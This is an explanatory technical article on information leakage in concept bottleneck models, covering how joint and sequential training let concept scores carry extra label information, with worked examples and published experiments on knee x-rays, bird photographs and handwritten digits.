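# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models and other imposed decompositions

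## What a concept bottleneck is and what it is meant to guarantee

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. The first part of the network scores a fixed list of named concepts in the input, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "red wing" in a photograph of a bird. The second part predicts the answer using only those scores. CBMs are one kind of imposed decomposition, in which the designer divides a task into named intermediate steps and builds that division into the network's architecture or into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Other kinds assign the steps to separate modules or combine a network with written rules.

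The best-known fault of CBMs is information leakage. The concept scores often contain more information about the answer than the concepts themselves do, and the second part of the network can use this extra information even though no named concept covers it. How much this matters depends on why people want the two steps.

In 2009, researchers built systems for recognising faces and animals that predicted attributes first and the answer afterwards. End-to-end networks, which learn to go from pixels to answer with no named step in between, soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach and gave it its present name. Its method turns almost any end-to-end network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and adding a loss term that pulls each unit towards its assigned concept.

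### The two parts and the three ways to train them

A radiologist grading osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray looks for bone spurs, narrowing of the space inside the joint and hardened bone beneath the cartilage, and bases the grade largely on these signs. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) for the same task, a concept predictor g takes the x-ray x and outputs a number, called a concept score, for each sign. A label predictor f then takes these scores and outputs the grade, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)).

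Training needs x-rays for which experts have supplied both the true concept values c and the true grade y. Users of the finished model need only the x-ray. Two losses are in play. The concept loss, Lc, measures how far the scores lie from the true concepts, and the task loss, Ly, measures how far the predicted grade lies from the true grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, where Σ stands for a sum over the training examples:

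- Independent training chooses g to minimise Σ Lc(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimise Σ Ly(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from true concepts and meets predicted ones only at test time.
- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise Σ Ly(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor learns from the scores of a finished concept predictor.
- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimise Σ [Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(g(x), c)].

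The concept weight λ sets how heavily concept errors are weighted relative to task errors in training. The joint model approaches an ordinary network with no concepts as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ grows without limit. At values in between, the task loss helps shape the concept scores. Koh and colleagues counted this as an advantage because the model could refine its version of each concept to predict the label better, but later critics object to it.

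### Soft and hard concepts

Most of the named concepts are either present or absent, but g usually passes f a soft representation of each one. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a real-valued quantity that expresses confidence that the concept is present. With hard concepts, the label predictor receives only 0 or 1 for each concept. The simplest way to produce hard concepts is to threshold each probability at 0.5. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead describes a method that averages the label predictions over the possible lists of zeros and ones, weighting each list by the probability that the concept predictor gives it, so the label predictor still never receives a fraction.

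A soft score is either a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, or a logit, the unbounded number that the network converts into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.982 and a logit of 6 to 0.998. Anyone who reads these probabilities will conclude "present" in both cases, but a label predictor that receives the logits gets two clearly different inputs.

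In their original work, Koh and colleagues passed logits, not probabilities, to the label predictors of their sequential and joint bird models. When they trained a joint bird model with probabilities instead, its task error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that squashing the logits into probabilities made optimisation harder. The conversion is reversible in principle, so a probability at full precision carries the same information as its logit, and a model that receives probabilities is just as soft as one that receives logits.

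### The two standard datasets

Much of the research on leakage uses the same two datasets as Koh and colleagues, and the way they prepared the concept labels affects how to interpret the results.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which compiles radiological and clinical data on people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points, each for one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, giving a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also assessed 18 other signs. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage. The ten they kept describe bone spurs, hardening and joint-space narrowing at various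 places in the knee. These concepts are ordinal, meaning that they take graded values rather than yes or no. They are also instance-level, meaning that each x-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

In the OAI data, radiologists assessed most of the signs only in patients who had a knee graded 2 or higher at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work on the same data, filled in zeros for everyone else, so the absence of a bone spur in those patients is an assumption derived from the grade.

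The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. Crowdworkers had annotated each image with 312 binary attributes. Because single annotations were unreliable, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, for example, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) points out that these 112 attributes express only 28 underlying properties, such as wing colour or beak length, each split into one yes-or-no question per value.

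The CUB concepts are therefore class-level, so every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels, even when the wing is out of sight, which adds some noise. A network could in principle predict all 112 attributes correctly by first recognising the species and then looking up its attributes, the reverse of the order the designer intended. This is much harder to do with OAI's instance-level labels.

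### What the 2020 experiments found

For OAI, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, an image network already trained on general photographs, and added a small three-layer network on top as the label predictor. For CUB, they used a larger image network, Inception-v3, and a single linear layer. They searched for the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose λ = 1 for OAI and λ = 0.01 for CUB. The bird model's training loss therefore weighted an error on any one attribute a hundredth as much as an equal error on the species.

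The table gives errors on held-out data. For OAI, these are root mean square errors (RMSE) on a grade from 0 to 3 and on concepts rescaled to a common spread. For CUB, they are the share of wrong answers.

| Model | OAI task RMSE | OAI concept RMSE | CUB task error | CUB concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
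| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

These figures are for image networks from 2020, so the comparison between rows now matters more than the values themselves. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. They also needed less data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays matched a standard network trained on all of them. On the birds, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The joint model closed most of that gap.

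It would be wrong to suspect leakage wherever a CBM does well. Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case, linear regression with normally distributed inputs, in which the named concepts help honestly. Let d be the number of input features, k the number of concepts, and σC² and σY² the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

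((k/d) σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features and concept noise variance a tenth of the label's, the bound is 0.1. Clean intermediate labels provide extra training information, so a model that learns from them can outperform one trained only on the noisy final label.

The joint bird model is harder to explain in this way. Its species error was 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequential model's, but its concept error was only slightly lower, at 0.031 compared with 0.034, or about 3.5 wrong attributes per photograph compared with 3.8. The few corrected attributes may have been ones that separate similar species, or the scores may have begun to carry information besides the attributes. Average concept error can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

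The case for imposing concepts also rested on a comparison with the main alternative, which is to train an ordinary network and look for the concepts in it afterwards. This is usually done with a linear probe, a model that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues fitted probes at several depths of the standard OAI network, and the best of them reached a concept RMSE of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models. A self-explaining neural network, which is trained to favour an interpretable internal representation but isn't given named concepts in advance, also scored 0.68 on the same test. On CUB, the probe got 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model can get a low error rate by usually answering "absent". The F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies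 the attributes that are present, was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck models.

A linear probe can fail even when the network represents the concept, because the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. But Koh and colleagues had a second argument that does not depend on the probe's accuracy. Even a successful probe shows only that the concept can be recovered from the activations, and gives no clear way to change that concept alone and see how the answer changes. An ordinary network that predicts concepts as an auxiliary task beside the label has the same limitation. Koh and colleagues argued that if practitioners already know which concepts they reason with, it is better to build them into the network than to hope that it learns them.

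Koh and colleagues also tested the models on altered photographs, in which they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new scene. Each species had its own category of scene, and they shuffled the pairings of species and scene between training and testing. A standard network, which could learn the scene instead of the bird, misidentified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds during training and the scene is a poor clue to it. The researchers cautioned that an arbitrary set of concepts would not bring the same benefit.

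### What the bottleneck promises

A CBM needs accuracy close to that of a standard network, but the reason to want one is what its structure seems to guarantee. The structure seems to ensure that the label depends only on the concepts, that a person can read the reasons for a prediction from the list of concepts, and that a person can correct wrong reasons and get a corrected prediction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) calls these aims predictability, interpretability and intervenability.

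To intervene on a concept, someone replaces its predicted score with the true value at test time and recomputes the label, leaving the other scores unchanged. If the network has scored a smudge on the x-ray as a bone spur, the radiologist sets that score to "absent" and obtains a new grade. With the OAI models she can enter the true value directly. Bird models that use logits have no finite true value to enter, because a certain "yes" corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They also changed all the attributes of one property together, so one answer about wing colour sets every wing-colour attribute. An intervention changes the input to f, so correcting the swelling score can improve the grade even if swelling helps to predict arthritis without causing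 it. Corrections reduced task error in most of Koh and colleagues' models, but not all.

The other promises rest on the claim that the label depends only on the concepts. If the scores also carry other information, the list of concepts only partly explains a prediction, and correcting a concept's score may overwrite that information too. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy on held-out data as evidence that the scores were aligned with the true concepts, but noted that accuracy alone did not determine how well interventions would work.

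### Leakage and how to define it

Leakage occurs when the concept scores carry information about the label, or about other concepts, that the true concept values do not. This breaks the bottleneck's intended guarantee that the label depends on the concepts alone. A precise definition requires one idea from information theory.

The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result of a fair coin toss you haven't seen has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. If a friend always reports the result correctly, the report removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between toss and report is 1 bit. If the friend answers at random, it is 0, and if the friend is right three times in four, it is about 0.19 bits. Some authors use nats instead of bits;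 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit of information, and identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. A real-valued score has no such limit. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for both, so it carries no information about which of the two is pictured. Suppose also that the concept predictor scores every bird of one species 0.92 and every bird of the other 0.97. Concept accuracy is perfect, because anyone would read both scores as "red wing". Yet the score carries a full bit about the species, and a label predictor can learn to tell the two apart with a threshold between 0.92 and 0.97.

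*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes the two forms of leakage as inequalities. Let C be the true value of one concept, Ĉ its score, Y the label and C′ the true value of another concept. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), as with the red wings. Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(Ĉ;C′) > I(C;C′), as when the score for wing colour reveals more about beak shape than the true wing colour does.

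Other papers define leakage differently. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, count any information about the input that the concepts do not account for, whether or not it helps predict the label. They argue that a CBM makes each score contain all the information about its concept but never requires it to contain only that information, so the word "bottleneck" is misleading. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts, or zero if it does not exceed it. This measure is easy to interpret, but it can be zero even when a model leaks, for instance because the model predicts many of its concepts badly.

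The limit depends on which concepts the designer included. A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out something in the input that helps to predict the label. I(Y;X|C) is then greater than zero, so someone who knows every true concept value could still learn more about the label by looking at the input. CBMs rely on this quantity being zero, which Havasi and colleagues call the Markovian assumption, but real concept lists often violate it.

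Two common extensions of the CBM respond to incomplete concept sets by letting more information through the bottleneck. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector of several numbers. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. A person intervenes by setting that probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors, but the network has still computed that vector from the whole image.

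A side channel is an extra path that carries information to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts, either directly from the input or through units with no assigned concept. It can recover accuracy lost to an incomplete concept set, but correcting one concept may then have little effect because the side channel can carry information about the same concept.

Definitions differ on whether a side channel counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the side channel as one more concept representation, which may leak like any other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* makes an exception for it, because a model with an open side channel can legitimately do better than its concepts allow. The exception is reasonable as far as honesty goes, since a designer who adds a side channel has said in advance that the concepts are not the whole explanation. In a plain CBM,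 by contrast, the extra information is hidden in scores named after concepts, so a reader of those scores has no warning of it.

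## Why training puts extra information into concept scores

Leakage has two causes, either of which can act alone. In joint training, the network can lower its total loss by encoding information about the label in the concept scores. Leakage also occurs when the concept predictor is trained without the label, because a real-valued score reflects how clearly a concept appears in the input as well as whether it appears, and that clarity depends on many other features.

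### How joint training rewards leakage

Havasi and colleagues illustrate the reward for leakage with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concept values are the same for every picture, and a label predictor given only those values has to guess. But if the concept predictor scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and tail slightly higher than fur for dogs, the label predictor can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

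Some constructed numbers, which are purely illustrative, show how much the network gains. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that a faithful concept predictor gives every animal 0.95 for fur and 0.95 for tail. A leaking one gives cats 0.95 and 0.90, and dogs 0.90 and 0.95. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is the cross-entropy, which for a concept that is present equals minus the natural logarithm of its score. Added over the two concepts, the concept loss for each picture is:

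- −ln 0.95 − ln 0.95 = 0.103 nats with the faithful scores
- −ln 0.95 − ln 0.90 = 0.157 nats with the leaking scores

Leaking therefore adds 0.054 nats to the concept loss. With the faithful scores, the label predictor can only give each animal a probability of 0.5, so the label loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. With the leaking scores, the label loss can fall almost to zero. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so leaking lowers this total as long as 0.054λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 12.8. Every score stays above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100% in both models.

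The threshold of 12.8 applies only to this small example, but it shows how unequal the trade between concept loss and label loss can be. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for their bird model, even a plainly false score would lower the total loss. Scoring every cat 0.05 for "tail" would add 2.94 nats to the concept loss on cats, but λ shrinks that penalty to 0.03 in the total. Havasi and colleagues warn that λ below 1 makes leakage worse. Leakage doesn't require visible errors, though, because a small gap between two high scores conveys the label just as well.

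A smaller gap also adds less to the concept loss. Suppose the label predictor subtracts the tail score from the fur score, multiplies the difference by a weight w, and converts the product into a probability of "cat". With a gap of 0.05 and w = 100, the product is a logit of 5 for cats and −5 for dogs. The model therefore assigns a probability of 99.3% to the right animal, and the label loss is 0.007 nats. If the gap shrinks, a larger weight can restore the same probability.

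| Higher and lower score | Added concept loss (nats) | Leaking pays until λ reaches about | Weight needed for 99.3% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.054 | 12.8 | 100 |
| 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.0106 | 66 | 500 |
| 0.95 and 0.949 | 0.00105 | 658 | 5,000 |

A finite concept weight λ cannot exclude leakage in principle, because there is always a gap small enough to make leaking worthwhile. In practice, leakage is limited because many training procedures penalise large weights, and a gap of 0.001 is useless if the scores of individual cats already vary by more than that.

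When concept scores are logits, the label predictor doesn't need large weights to use the leaked information. A cat with logits of 6 for fur and 4 for tail has a concept loss only 0.016 nats higher than one with 6 for both, so leaking lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 44. Raising the logits to 10 and 8 gives the label predictor the same gap of 2, but reduces the extra concept loss to 0.0003 nats and raises the threshold to about 2,400.

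Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They trained CBMs with different concept weights λ and measured leakage with scores based on mutual information, which run from 0 to 1. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and it stayed higher in models that passed on logits than in models that passed on probabilities. Raising λ much above 10 did not help, because the models often learned the task badly, and either their task accuracy dropped or their leakage rose again.

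One of their synthetic tasks has two concepts and a label that is positive if at least one of them is present. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept formed clusters that depended on the second concept and on the label, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model with hard concepts. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of those scores looked more like the label's than the first concept's.

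Joint training can also reward leakage when the label predictor is too simple. Designers often make it a single linear layer so that people can read its weights. But if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two signs is present, no weighted sum of the two true values can express that rule. The network then does better if the score for one sign shifts according to the other. When Parisini and colleagues gave a linear label predictor tasks that a linear rule could not solve, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. Giving the concept loss a high weight generally did not compensate for the mismatch.

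### Leakage without a reward

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training and suggested training the concept predictor without the label, as sequential training does. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequentially trained models still leak, even when the concepts are unrelated to the label, as in their experiment on odd and even digits.

In one geometric explanation, a concept predictor divides the space of possible inputs into a region where the concept is present and a region where it is absent, separated by a decision surface. The true concept value indicates only which side of the surface an input is on, while a soft score also reflects how far the input is from it.

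In the simplest case, the predictor is linear and outputs the logit w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. This logit equals the signed distance from x to the decision surface times ‖w‖, the fixed length of w, so it gives the input's exact position along the direction perpendicular to the surface. Anything else that varies along that direction, such as size, brightness or species, also affects the score. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection of the data onto the directions of the predictor's weights, which preserves some of the data's structure.

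Each additional concept adds another coordinate. If there are as many concepts as input features and their weight directions are linearly independent, anyone who knows the weights can reconstruct the whole input from the logits. An image has far more dimensions than there are concepts, so most of the image is lost, but the part that remains may include information beyond the concepts. In a deep network, the same argument applies to the last layer before the scores, where each logit is a weighted sum of learned features rather than raw ones.

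This is how two red-winged species could end up with scores of 0.92 and 0.97 for "red wing" without any training on species. If one has a small, dull patch of red and the other a large, bright one, photographs of the first will tend to lie closer to the surface. A label predictor trained later can learn to use this difference.

Mahinpei and colleagues illustrated the geometry with a synthetic dataset that has two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of the points have a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative points cuts across the concepts. The researchers first trained the concept predictor, then trained the label predictor on its scores. They compared this model with ones that used the true concepts or the raw features.

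| What the model used to predict the label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept scores without a final squashing step | 95.9% |
| Concept scores squashed into the range 0 to 1 | 89.5% |
| The two input features directly | 99.3% |

The concept predictor picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its scores were much more useful than the true concepts. Because the concepts are mutually exclusive, the three scores lie on a plane. The researchers plotted that plane and saw a mildly distorted copy of the original data, with the border between the labels largely intact. The dataset favours this outcome because its two input features fit on a plane without loss. Even so, the result shows that a concept predictor trained without the label can pass most of the information in the input to the next stage.

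The drop from 95.9% to 89.5% comes from the squashing step, which bends the border and makes it harder to learn. Design choices such as the output function, the architecture and the learning rate therefore affect how much of the extra information the label predictor can use. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that good task accuracy in a CBM is not evidence that the named concepts are related to the label.

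### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues base their objection to the word "bottleneck" on two properties a score can have. A score is sufficient for its concept if it contains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss trains scores to be sufficient, but not to be minimal.

Take one concept C and its score Ĉ, and write H(C) for the uncertainty about C before anyone sees the score. The average cross-entropy loss Lc for that concept can never fall below the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. It follows that

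I(Ĉ;C) ≥ H(C) − Lc.

H(C) depends only on the data, so reducing the loss guarantees that the score contains more information about its concept. No term in this expression measures what else the score contains. Minimality is a separate condition,

I(Ĉ;X|C) = 0,

which means that for someone who already knows the true concept value, the score reveals nothing more about the input X. An ordinary CBM outputs one fixed score for each image, so it meets this condition only if all images with the same true value get the same score. Every furry animal would need an identical score for "fur". The leaking cat and dog scores violate the condition, and so do the scores that depend on distance from a decision surface.

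Almudévar and colleagues add that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept objective. This is almost literally true of logits. When a concept is present and its logit is around 20, the concept loss is about two billionths of a nat, so the digits after the decimal point could store almost anything without noticeably changing the loss. But the concept loss does limit extra information somewhat, because it is lowest when each score equals the actual probability of the concept given the image. If every image showed with certainty which concepts were present, and training reached that minimum exactly, all present concepts would score 1, all absent ones would score 0, and the probabilities would contain no extra information.

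Training in practice stops short of that point, and real images are often ambiguous. If a blurred wing scores 0.6 and a sharp one 0.99, the difference gives the label predictor information about the photograph, even though both scores accurately reflect uncertainty about the concept. Minimality rules out this kind of uncertainty as well as any encoding of the label, so it is much stricter than a ban on encoding the label.

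Almudévar and colleagues tested whether scores keep information that is useless for predicting the label. They trained CBMs on two image datasets in which every varying factor was known, and left some factors out of the concept list, including one that helped determine the label and one that did not. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about each omitted factor, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In Shapes3D, which shows computer-generated objects in a room, the reduction was 18.1% for the floor and wall colours, which helped determine the label, and 20.6% for the orientation, which did not. In MPI3D, it was 28.1% for the factor that helped determine the label and 7.4% for the one that did not.

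The Shapes3D result is hard to explain by reward, because the network gained nothing by keeping the orientation. The MPI3D result would fit if reward also plays a part, although one factor may just be easier to detect in the images. Almudévar and colleagues respond by adding a penalty that enforces minimality.

### Incomplete concepts strengthen the pressure

CBMs rely on the Markovian assumption, also called the Markov condition:

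I(Y;X|C) = 0,

where C now stands for the full list of true concepts. If the list is incomplete, the condition fails, and a model that honours the bottleneck can't match one that sees the whole input.

Adding information from the image to the true concepts can lower the minimum label loss by at most the same quantity, I(Y;X|C). The lowest cross-entropy that any label predictor can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains given its inputs, a standard result that Espinosa Zarlenga uses in a proof. This minimum is H(Y|C) with only the true concepts and H(Y|C,X) with the whole image as well, and the difference is exactly I(Y;X|C). For the cats and dogs it is 0.693 nats, since the image determines the label and the concepts give no information about it. If ten equally common species shared the same concepts, it would be 2.30 nats. For the same added concept loss, leaking would then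 reduce the total loss up to a λ more than three times as high.

Havasi and colleagues turn this into a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and the input give together. Suppose we add lizards, which have a tail but no fur, and make the three animals equally common. The label then has 1.099 nats of uncertainty, and the concepts remove 0.637 nats by separating lizards from the other two animals. Completeness is 0.58, and the other 0.462 nats are available only to a model that also uses information in the input that the concepts leave out.

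*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the scores Ĉ provide about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. The network computes the scores from the input X, so leakage can't exceed I(Y;X|C). A concept set is complete if the input provides no further information about the label once the concepts are known. In that case I(Y;X|C) is zero, so leakage is impossible under this definition.

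Training can still reward leakage when the concept set is complete, because the label predictor receives only the network's estimates of the concepts. In the CUB bird data, each species has its own profile of attributes, so the concept set is complete by construction. A label predictor that Parisini and colleagues trained and tested on the true attributes reached 100% accuracy, but Koh and colleagues' independent model, which used predicted attributes, misidentified 24% of the birds. Extra information about the species can help a joint model compensate for wrong attributes. For example, if the wing colour score also reflects beak shape, the label predictor can draw on it when the beak score is wrong. Parisini and colleagues suggest this kind of error correction as one benefit of inter-concept leakage. Each score can therefore leak under the definitions that compare it with its own concept,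 even though the true concepts together fully determine the species.

Outside such prepared datasets, concept sets are usually incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes this to the expense of labelling many concepts for every example and the difficulty of knowing in advance which concepts a task will need. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. Joint training then rewards the model for encoding any evidence of spread in the score for tumour grade, so when a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

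When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The increase was clear at low and intermediate values of the concept weight λ. A high λ penalizes distorted scores more heavily, but the missing information remains just as useful for predicting the label.

### What gradient training adds to the proofs

The inequalities above and the arithmetic of the cat and dog example prove what information a score can carry and when a leaking model has a lower loss than a faithful one. Training may still not find the leaking model. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and it can miss a better solution.

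Training the cat and dog model could even get stuck. Let Δ be the gap between the fur and tail scores, and let w again be the weight that the label predictor puts on it. The gradient of the label loss with respect to Δ is proportional to w, and the gradient with respect to w is proportional to Δ. If Δ and w are both exactly zero, the label loss changes neither, although a leaking solution with a much lower loss exists.

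Distance from the decision surface leaks into concept scores even when training doesn't reward it, and this plausibly gives joint training an initial difference to amplify. Cats and dogs look different, so their average scores for fur and tail are unlikely to be exactly equal. Even a tiny difference lets w grow, a larger w increases the benefit of widening the gap, and a wider gap increases w again. These steps follow from the formulas in the small example, but for a large image network they are only a plausible explanation.

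The same caution applies to where the extra information ends up. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that gradient descent tends to find the simplest of several equally good solutions. If training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, the simplest solution may be to leave each concept's information where it is and store only the missing information elsewhere.

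## Experiments with missing or irrelevant concepts

If the bottleneck works, a model can predict the label no better than its concepts allow. Researchers can therefore test directly for leakage by choosing concepts that are too few or too irrelevant to determine the label. They measure how well the label can be predicted from the concepts' true values, usually by training a small predictor on those values alone. Then they train a CBM with the same concepts. A CBM without leakage should do no better than the small predictor, and will usually do worse because it has to estimate the concepts and gets some of them wrong. If the CBM does clearly better, its concept scores are leaking extra information about the label.

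### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues ran this test on the knee x-rays. They shrank the bottleneck to a single unit for one of the ten concepts, and repeated this for every concept with joint, sequential and independent training. They kept λ at 1, as Koh and colleagues had. For comparison, they used a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' value for that one concept. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, averaged over five training runs. The standard deviation between runs was always below 0.01.

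| Concept in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
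| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint model had a lower error than the oracle with every concept, by between 0.11 and 0.36. Its errors of 0.44 to 0.50 were close to the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues measured for a standard network with no bottleneck. The joint model's error depended little on which concept it had. The oracle did much worse with concept 10 than with concept 3, because concept 10 reveals less about the grade, yet the joint model did slightly better with concept 10.

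A single unit can leak the arthritis grade because the grade is a single number. A score meant to track the size of one bone spur can instead track the overall severity of the arthritis, leaving little for the label predictor to compute. It would be much harder to convey which of 200 bird species is in a photograph through a single unit, so the x-rays are a favourable case for this kind of leak.

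In the last row the order reverses, and the oracle's error of 0.16 is far below the joint model's 0.42. Two limits explain this. A model that uses only its concepts is limited by how well the true concepts predict the grade, and a model that works from the x-ray is limited by how much it can extract from the image. With one concept, the first limit is tighter, and the joint model avoids it. With all ten, the true concepts almost determine the grade, but the CBM still has to estimate them from the image, whereas the oracle receives the radiologists' readings. The zeros that Koh and colleagues filled in for missing readings probably help the oracle too, because a row of zeros strongly suggests the lowest grade.

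The comparison with ten concepts therefore can't show whether the joint model leaks. A model could leak heavily and still have an error of 0.42, because how accurately it reads the images limits how low its error can go. The change from one concept to ten is more informative. It reduced the oracle's error by 0.43 to 0.64 but the joint model's by only 0.02 to 0.08, so the joint model's single unit, whichever concept it stood for, already carried nearly all the information the model needed.

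### Concepts that say nothing about the label

Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the sequential and independent models performed much like the oracle, and attributed this to the lack of incentive to learn the grade. Mahinpei and colleagues tested that explanation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to classify a digit as odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They used a subset with equal numbers of odd and even digits, and excluded every 4 and 5 from the training and test data.

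The true value of both concepts is then "no" for every image, so the true values carry no information, and a parity predictor that used them could only guess. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the model sequentially and passed the two probabilities to the label predictor. Both parts were networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Accuracy on the test images was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Answering a balanced yes-or-no question with 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

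Parity played no part in training the concept predictor, so training incentives can't explain the result. The likely cause is that soft scores depend on distance from the decision surface. To check this, Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. Its correlation was −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5". In this subset, that component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The scores carried partial information about the component, and the label predictor used it.

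The figure of 69% therefore depends on the main direction of variation in the images happening to relate to parity. Otherwise, the same scores might have been of little use. The concepts may also be less irrelevant than they look, because 4 is even and 5 is odd. To address this, Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly generated concepts, which also leaked information.

The x-ray table already suggested that sequential training is not safe. The sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and tied with it on the tenth. Their average advantage over the oracle was 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the joint models. "Similar to the oracle" is a fair description of a gap that size, but most of the individual gaps are several times larger than the variation between training runs.

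Some of this advantage may have causes other than leakage. Radiologists' readings contain errors, and a network trained on thousands of x-rays may average some of them out, so its estimate of a bone spur could predict the grade better than a single reading does. The independent models also beat the oracle on six concepts, by up to 0.05, although they use the same label predictor as the oracle and so can't have learned to decode leaked information. This is probably because an uncertain concept gets an intermediate score, which produces an intermediate grade, and hedging this way lowers squared error.

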